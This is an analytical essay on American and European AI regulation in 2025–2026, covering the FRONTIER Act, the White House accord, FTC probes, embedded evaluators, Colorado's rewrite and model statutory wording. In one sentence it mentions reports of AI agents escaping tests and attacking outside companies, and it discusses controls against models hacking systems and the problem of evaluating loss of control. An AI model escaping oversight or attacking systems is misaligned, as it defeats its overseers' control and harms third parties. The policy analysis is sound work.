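Congress is considering a national version of these rules. The most developed bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and then divided into separate bills so that fewer committees would consider each one.

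The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish model cards, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), coverage would depend partly on how much a company spends on AI research and development, so start-ups would avoid most of the requirements. Spending may be a more durable test than a fixed number of training operations, which more efficient methods can make obsolete, but it could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

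The bill requires audits, so it resembles the Illinois law more than California's. According to Trahan's office, as reported in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The states had already prepared for a limited form of this. California and New York let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. Illinois has a process for recognising federal standards, described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but will accept federal rules only if they also require equivalent audits.

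Anthropic has also proposed a Frontier Model Transparency Framework as a model for legislation by states, Congress or other countries. It would apply only to the largest developers and focus on disclosure. The think tank CSIS ranks it among the lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared. CSIS was surprised that the framework does not require developers to protect model weights, which every other set requires and Anthropic's own safety policy treats as essential.

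Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. By November Trahan was reportedly rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. It would also require companies to report more safety incidents, and to disclose and audit their use of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its new session in January will have to start again.

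## 2026: the White House accord and the argument over a federal law

While members of Congress worked on the FRONTIER Act, the Trump administration relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release. In September, six companies signed an accord on supervising themselves. By then, the heads of several of those companies were asking for binding rules.

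### Voluntary review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he had been due to sign a more ambitious draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

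The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The criteria are narrow enough to exclude a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

Just Security considers the order's main flaw to be that it is voluntary, and so cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Voluntary review can still be useful while the leading developers cooperate, since officials learn about a model's abilities before attackers can use it. But the companies most likely to cooperate are probably not the ones that most need checking.

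### Companies ask for rules

In mid-September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and published a warning about AI that prompted many others. There were also reports that AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside companies. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei then published an essay arguing that developers should slow down until safeguards caught up. He thought the most effective method was to regulate every frontier developer in the United States, with compulsory transparency, third-party audits and permanent evaluators inside each company. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right."

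On 15 September OpenAI endorsed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits. The company had supported state laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### One page and six signatures

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The commitment fits on one page, with the signatures on another. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it, including four layers of control that each company should have:

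1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

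The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Zuckerberg told reporters it was only a start (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House pledge. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, pointed out that the accord also left out the slowdown that some of its signatories had just called for.

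### A test from foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can impose conditions on companies. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A former CFIUS official applied the same standard to the accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

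The official objects mainly to the sentence "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The official found "will" only in the promise to hold meetings. This reading is a little harsh, since the companies declare at the end of the accord that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. But even a firm commitment to the four layers would leave much undecided.

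| Requirement | What the accord offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Controls, a team to check them, and a duty to fix problems | How much risk is too much, and when a company must hold back a model |
| Verifiable | An outside auditor | What "robust" controls are, and how to measure alignment |
| Monitorable | Reports to a board committee | What the government or public may see |
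| Enforceable | A "morally binding" promise | Who decides that a company has broken it, and what happens then |

A company could therefore receive an alarming audit, keep it private, release the model while it worked on the problem, and claim to have honoured the accord. Wheeler (2026) also objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that developers can still define the scope of their own oversight.

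The comparison with CFIUS also shows why the accord's text is so weak. A company accepts the committee's conditions because it wants an investment to go ahead. The accord's signatories needed no permission to train or release their models, so the government had little to offer in return for firmer promises.

### How a promise can become enforceable

A voluntary commitment can acquire legal force without a new statute, most directly through consumer protection law, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that had no duty to promise an independent audit can still deceive its customers by falsely claiming to have had one. The libertarian Cato Institute counts this in the accord's favour, because the FTC may be able to punish a developer that breaks a public commitment.

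The FTC had begun investigating possible harm to consumers from AI that summer, and it disclosed the inquiry on 30 September, the day after the signing. In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Those documents would let its lawyers compare what the companies advertised with what they did. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. The inquiry also covers METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November the agency had taken no formal action against either company.

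The inquiry is good evidence that general law can force a developer to hand over internal records, but not that the accord is enforceable, since the incidents behind the inquiry happened before anyone signed. Courts also tend to excuse "puffery", boasting too vague for a sensible customer to rely on. Lotshaw (2026), in *FTC Backs Oil Cos. Against DC Climate Deception Suit*, reports that on 4 December the FTC itself argued that a lawsuit accusing four oil companies of misleading consumers about climate change was aimed at puffery. A belief that companies "should" have "robust" controls may be just as hard to prosecute. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises, and it does not stop them from openly withdrawing a promise.

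Enforcement also depends on who runs the FTC. The agency has five seats but only two members, both Republicans. Trump dismissed the two Democratic members in 2025, which gave the White House more control, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs a presidential task force on AI. Curi notes that the agency's attention to Anthropic fits the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. States can also bring their own cases. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws.

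Customers can also make a developer's promise binding by writing it into a purchase agreement, which lets them sue if the developer breaks it. The federal government can do this on a large scale. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how the government made a set of cybersecurity guidelines binding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published them as voluntary advice in 2014. Officials built them into the annual audits of federal agencies in 2016, and a 2017 executive order made agencies use them or risk cuts to their technology budgets. The guidelines then spread to government contractors. Ohio, Utah and other states later gave companies that followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

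President Obama's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code, had no such success. It was meant for companies across the economy, most of which did not depend on government contracts or funding. The administration drafted a bill in 2015 to make the code enforceable, but no member of Congress would sponsor it. Liu thinks AI is closer to the cybersecurity case because the government is already a major customer. But the government can also use its buying power to weaken safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

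Negligence law could eventually hold companies that never signed the accord to its terms. If most frontier developers hire outside auditors, one that does not may have trouble defending itself when its AI harms someone, because courts can treat common practice as the standard of care. The Cato Institute raises this possibility but notes that the courts would have to settle it, which takes time. A case could also begin only after someone had been injured. Following the accord would not guarantee a defence either, because a court can decide that a whole industry has been careless.

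### Evaluators inside the companies

The accord leaves each company to decide how much its outside auditor may see. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some evaluators far more access than the text requires. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

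OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

People working inside a company can notice problems that nobody thought to show them, which is a large advantage over reviewing a finished report. But both companies can withhold evidence that readers need. Even narrow redactions can remove the reasons for a conclusion, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. The agreed scope may matter more than redactions in OpenAI's case, because an evaluator cannot report on a system it was not allowed to examine.

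The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's power. Examiners work for public authorities that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators of this kind at every frontier developer, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### The case for a law

A statute would cover every developer that met its definition, including Microsoft, Amazon and companies that do not exist yet. The Cato Institute, which generally approves of the accord, asks what would happen if a new frontier developer decided not to follow it. Under the accord alone, probably nothing would happen until the company harmed someone or misled its customers.

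A law would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Anthropic's six-week delay could let rivals catch up, such as Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A developer eight weeks ahead of its nearest American rival would have only a two-week lead left if it waited six weeks alone, but would keep its eight-week lead if a law made its rival wait six weeks too.

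Amodei's proposals fit this reasoning. On 30 November he asked Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research on its successors, roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait. A company that wanted more restraint than it could sustain alone would make this request, but so might one that expected Congress to refuse and wanted credit for asking.

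Legal duties are easier to check if the legislature defines them well. A statute can specify which incidents a developer must report and what records it must keep, and can punish false statements about either. Without a definition, two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company's controls are "robust" and have no authoritative source to settle the question.

Laws also stay in force when a company's leadership changes. Individual executives signed the accord, and their successors may not feel bound by it. Even under the same management, a company can drop a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic had already done with its pause pledge. A company can lobby against a statute, but it cannot repeal one on its own.

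Some opponents of regulation have reason to want a statute because it can limit what officials do. The Cato Institute complains that the accord leaves the executive free to punish developers with little justification because it does not define the government's powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, even though the administration's published policy was voluntary cooperation. A statute could state when officials may order a suspension, how long it may last, and how a company can appeal.

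### Immature science and rules that age

Many critics doubt that anyone knows enough to write such a law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, says there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The framework leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of its duties depend on the phrase. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

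This objection is stronger against some duties than others. A ban on releasing dangerous models and Amodei's proposal to let the government halt a model both require a reliable test of danger. A duty to report break-ins, keep records or admit evaluators requires no such test, and it would produce evidence for better ones. The voluntary system needs the same science, because the accord's auditors also have to decide whether a model is under control.

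Rules written now may also fit badly in a few years. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House task force report. British embryo law had still not changed two years after the regulator recommended a longer limit, which suggests that legislatures can be slow to repair old rules. The usual solution is to put the basic duty in the statute and let an agency revise the technical details, as New York has done.

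That answer gives the agency more power, which worries Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that Amodei spends pages on how to make AI behave as intended but none on how to make sure the officials who could shut it down do too. Court review and time limits on emergency orders would reduce this danger, but any agency strong enough to stop a reckless developer could also make a serious mistake.

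### Who gains from regulation

Le Pogam also suspects that the largest companies would write the rules and keep everyone else out, since only they can afford the lawyers. Compliance could indeed weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If it cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.02 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion and 10 per cent at one that earns $100 million. The state laws limit this disparity by applying most of their duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the same costs would be at most 2 per cent. A growing company just above that threshold would still spend a larger share of its revenue on compliance than the largest companies.

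Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). His essay of 30 November appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had good reason to look responsible. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, reports that he also backed three bills to tighten export controls on technology such as AI chips. These controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. OpenAI endorsed only parts of the FRONTIER Act, which let it support audits publicly without accepting the whole bill.

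These interests are a reason to read the companies' proposals closely, but they do not make the proposals wrong. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that sincerely wanted restraint would also ask for a binding rule. Better evidence of sincerity is a company's support for terms that would hurt it, such as auditors it cannot choose or penalties large enough to matter. The worry about incumbents is also stronger for the accord than for a federal law. Under the accord, six of the largest companies meet to set standards that smaller ones may later have to follow, whereas smaller companies could at least testify against a bill in Congress.

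### Rivals abroad

Trump has argued that tight regulation would slow economic growth and weaken the United States in its competition with China, according to ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name*. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If a compulsory 90-day wait delayed each new generation of American models by the full 90 days, and Chinese developers did not slow down, two generations would use up a six-month lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because developers could continue their research with older models during the wait.

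The objection is therefore serious for a legal speed limit but applies little to audits or incident reports, which need not delay a model by months. Export controls might preserve part of the lead, but they are also likely to make cooperation harder. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the two governments have agreed to restart talks on AI risks, and suggests that Executive Order 14409 gave the American side something to bring to the talks. A federal law would give it more, because a government that does not restrain its own companies has trouble asking others to restrain theirs.

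### Private governance as an alternative

The Cato Institute makes the best case for leaving the work to private bodies. Under the accord, specialist auditors can find a flaw before it hurts anyone, and companies can choose their auditors without waiting for the government to license them. Standards can change as quickly as the technology. If something goes wrong, audit records will help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident.

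These are real advantages, but private schemes have a mixed record. Peer inspection, backed by a regulator, seems to have worked for nuclear operators, but outside certification had no discernible effect on chemical companies' emissions. Frontier developers choose and pay their auditors, as the chemical companies did, and the accord gives no regulator the power to act on the auditors' findings. Private evaluators are likely to remain necessary because most agencies lack their expertise. They would be more effective if a law guaranteed their access and required companies to respond to their findings.

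Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also seek a middle course between industry self-regulation and strict government approval of every powerful system. The public seems to want more government control of AI but to have little trust that the government can provide it. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports a poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control. Yet a February Pew Research Center report, cited by Liu, found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

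Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). This makes a safety law more likely, but Trump still opposed one when he signed the accord, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

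## 2025–2026: AI rules revoked, delayed and overridden, and what makes a law last

Laws erode too, so a federal statute would not end the argument over AI rules. Since January 2025, governments have revoked one set of AI rules, replaced another before it took effect, postponed a third and tried several times to override American state laws. A law that remains in place can also have little effect because nobody enforces it.

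### Revoked with one signature

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report the training of AI models above 10²⁶ computing operations and share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but had not finished it. A finished regulation would have been slower to remove, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal, take public comments and give reasons.

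Some of the order's ideas survived because others had adopted them. CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in state bills to the order. The federal AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But these companies take part by choice, whereas the order required them to report.

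### Replaced before it began

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement* explains that businesses would have had to assess each system's impact, run a governance programme and guard against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but publicly asked the legislature to revisit it.

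Legislators repeatedly failed to agree on changes and moved the start date from February to June 2026. In April xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department brought a case too. On 27 April a federal court temporarily barred enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general also confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, so nobody ever had to comply with the original.

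The new law mainly requires notice. A company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, and explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days. It must also offer a human review where this is "commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the legislature removed the duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessments.

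The new law is stricter in a few ways. Small businesses lost their exemption, and companies can no longer defend themselves by showing that they complied with a recognised risk standard, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). But the original law tried to prevent discrimination, while the new one mostly helps people find out about a decision and challenge it afterwards.

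The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has until then to adopt detailed rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the state had scheduled a hearing on the rules for 26 October and that xAI's case was still going on.

### Postponed in Europe

The EU's AI Act also sets duties for high-risk systems. These were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them a few weeks before that date. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment has been in force since 27 July. It did not postpone the separate duties for frontier models.

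The official reasons for the delay are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities to check compliance, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, said the change was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The same article mentions lobbying by large technology companies and pressure from Washington.

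The official reason is believable. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original date was practically impossible to meet. But accepting that reason also means that a legislature can set a deadline, fail to finish the standards companies need, and then cite its own lateness as grounds for delay. Companies that prepared on time gained nothing over those that waited, so all of them have less reason to prepare for December 2027.

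The amendment also tightened some rules. It banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, and halved a grace period for labelling AI-generated content to three months. But companies that once had to ensure their staff understood AI now only have to "take measures to support" that understanding, and a breach of that duty would be hard to prove. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only gave Brussels more time.

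A retreat from AI rules in one place can make a retreat elsewhere easier to defend. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's delay among the developments that led to Colorado's rewrite. Polis convened the working group behind the new law in autumn 2025, months before EU lawmakers agreed on the delay in May 2026, so the delay cannot have started the process, but Colorado's legislators could cite it when they voted.

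### Overridden from Washington

Congress can pre-empt state AI laws, but so far it has refused to. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). By November, Republicans were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

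The administration then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 act would be invalid wherever it conflicted with federal regulation.

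Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has consistently argued that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant can persuade a legislature to weaken a law or not pass it.

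Utah may be an example of the administration getting the result of pre-emption without having to win a vote in Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate, though nobody can know whether it would have passed without the letter. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later unseated a state senator in a primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to introduce the bill again.

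Federal bills use two kinds of pre-emption. A federal ceiling cancels state rules on the same subject even if they are stricter, while a federal floor cancels only weaker ones. Suppose Congress required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks but not to hire auditors. Illinois would lose its annual audit requirement under a ceiling but keep it under a floor.

The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing it. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Its section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan outlined a rewrite on 19 November that would turn this section into a federal minimum that states could exceed.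 She has not released the full text, and the original bill was still in committee, so no federal statute overrides state AI laws as of early December.

The technology industry has a serious argument for one national rule. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses, and that some services might leave states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue expected from faster adoption of AI.

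The argument is weaker for frontier AI than for other uses, because the California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar and largely spare small companies. Fiefia, who was on the same panel, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. He objected to a three-year freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal floor would let states respond to new risks, but when two laws differ, courts would have to decide which protects people more.

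### In force but not enforced

Under-enforcement is the hardest kind of erosion to notice, because no legislature votes for it and the law's text stays the same. Most of the websites in webXray's audit set advertising cookies after visitors sent an opt-out signal that California law requires businesses to honour. AI laws could also go unenforced, and several weaknesses in Colorado's new one make that likely.

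The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is two days of work a week for a law that covers hiring, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and public services. The law gives consumers no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its duties.

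Until 2030 the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a breach, if correction seems possible, before going to court. A company that breaks the law carelessly for the first time can therefore wait for a notice, fix the problem and avoid the fine of up to $20,000. The grace period does not protect companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it may help honest firms that misunderstood the rules. But it removes much of the reason to check for breaches before the state does.

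The law requires the attorney general to report every January, from 2028, how many cases the office has brought and how many grace periods it has offered. These reports would help the public notice weak enforcement. However, the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the grace period, and the subsection expires on 1 January 2030, so the law guarantees only two reports.

### Why some older laws lasted

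In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed what happened to several American reforms after they passed. The reforms were meant to serve the general public at the expense of organised interests. One of these, the Tax Reform Act of 1986, cut the top rate of income tax from 50 to 28 per cent and paid for it by closing tax breaks. Congress soon began adding new breaks, and by 1993 it had raised the top rate to 39.6 per cent. The benefits of a simpler tax code were spread thinly over millions of people, while each industry that wanted its tax break back had a strong reason to keep lobbying.

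Airline deregulation lasted much better. In 1978 Congress ended federal control of fares and routes, and the agency that had regulated them closed at the end of 1984. New airlines entered the market, and established ones built networks around large hub airports. Restoring the old system would have reduced the value of those investments, and no agency was left to run it. Patashnik concludes that reforms last when they change institutions and give people reasons to invest in the new arrangement. The evidence is a small set of case studies, so it is better for showing how this can happen than how often it does.

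*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, traced every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and recorded whether Congress had ended it, restructured it or changed its budget. Terminations were common, although many people think government programmes are permanent. A programme was most at risk when the balance of parties in Congress had moved far from what it was when the programme began.

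In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan used survival analysis, which estimates the risk of an event over time, to study when Congress amends major laws. They found that Congress was more likely to amend laws passed under divided government, when no single party controls the presidency and both chambers. This may be because such laws are compromises that both sides hope to improve later. But an amendment can strengthen a law as well as erode it.

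A federal AI law passed in 2027 would also come from a divided government, so if this pattern holds, Congress would probably revise it early. But the law would need support from both parties, which might protect it from repeal after the next election.

Patashnik's work also helps explain why delay puts a law at risk. Because Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, few businesses had spent money on compliance that would be wasted if the law were scrapped. A law that has been in force for several years is likely to have more defenders, including auditors paid to check compliance, companies that have already paid to comply and people it has protected.

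### Nine requirements

None of these studies tested features such as inspection rights or the size of fines. The requirements below come from both the studies' results and the failures in earlier cases, and each has a drawback.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A duty precise enough to breach | Developers decide for themselves what "frontier" or "robust" means | Companies may satisfy the wording and miss the purpose |
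| Thresholds an agency can update | The law covers the wrong models after a few years | The agency can also weaken them |
| A right of inspection | Breaches inside a company stay hidden | Inspectors need scarce skills and may leak secrets |
| Penalties scaled to the gain | A fixed fine becomes a price | Courts have to estimate what a company gained |
| A funded enforcer and more than one route to court | One understaffed or unwilling official can let the law lapse | Enforcement costs money, and enforcers may disagree |
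| Protected whistleblowers | Employees who see a breach keep quiet | Some reports will be mistaken |
| Groups that gain from the law | After it passes, only its opponents keep lobbying | They may defend rules that no longer help |
| Scheduled review without automatic expiry | The law goes out of date or lapses by default | If legislators ignore the review, bad rules stay |
| Reciprocity abroad | Foreign rivals gain by not following the rules | Negotiation is slow, and other governments may not enforce |

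If an agency sets the thresholds, the statute can require public comment and published evidence for any change, so that an agency friendly to the companies it regulates cannot quietly loosen them. The statute should also explicitly give the agency the power to set thresholds, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

The Great American AI Act shows the risk of automatic expiry. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the act's main duties for frontier developers would have ended after three years. Saxena reports that its pre-emption of state laws would also have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. A later Congress could have renewed the pre-emption without the duties, leaving developers with neither federal nor state rules on how they build models. Defenders of automatic expiry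 argue that it forces legislators to reconsider rules written for an older technology. A proposal from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn would instead have the White House science office assess the frontier duties every year and recommend updates, although it too would pre-empt state laws on catastrophic risk.

Reciprocity provisions also need careful wording. A law can apply to every developer that sells in the country, wherever it is based, and accept audits from countries with equivalent rules. It should not include a competitor clause that suspends developers' duties whenever a foreign rival fails to match them, because at least one rival will nearly always fall short.

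### From a promise to a clause

Suppose a legislature wants to enact the promise "do not release a model without adequate safeguards". As it stands, the sentence does not define release, adequacy or who judges it. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, had a similar gap, because it banned releases that posed an "unreasonable risk" and left a court to decide afterwards what was reasonable. A more precise clause might read:

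1. A developer may not give the public or any customer access to a covered model, even as a preview, until it has run the tests in the Schedule and applied the safeguards that the Schedule requires for the results.
2. Safeguards are adequate if a licensed evaluator, assigned by the agency, finds that they meet the standard in the Schedule. The developer must send this finding to the agency 14 days before release.
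3. The agency must review the Schedule every year and may change it after public comment. The Schedule stays in force until the agency does so.
4. The agency may inspect the model and its test records at any time. If it has evidence of a breach, it may suspend access for 30 days, and a court may extend the suspension.
5. A developer that breaches paragraph 1 must pay up to four times what it gained. The agency or any state attorney general may sue.

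Including the word "preview" closes the gap Google used when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report. The agency assigns the evaluator so developers cannot choose a lenient one. The evaluator must also judge whether the safeguards work, which auditors in Illinois do not have to do. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) similarly has licensed reviewers assess the "adequacy" of a very large developer's framework.

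The Schedule is the hardest part to write. Suppose it requires safeguards to block 99 per cent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. A developer whose model blocks 985 of 1,000 test attempts has clearly failed. But a model that passes may still be unsafe, because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A better standard would measure how often a determined attacker succeeds within, say, a week. The agency can correct a mistake like this in its annual review.

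The EU chose a broader standard for its ban on sexual images made without consent. A company may not sell a system that foreseeably produces them unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Parliament and Council explain that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This wording will stay useful longer than a percentage would, but companies and regulators will argue about what "sufficiently" means.

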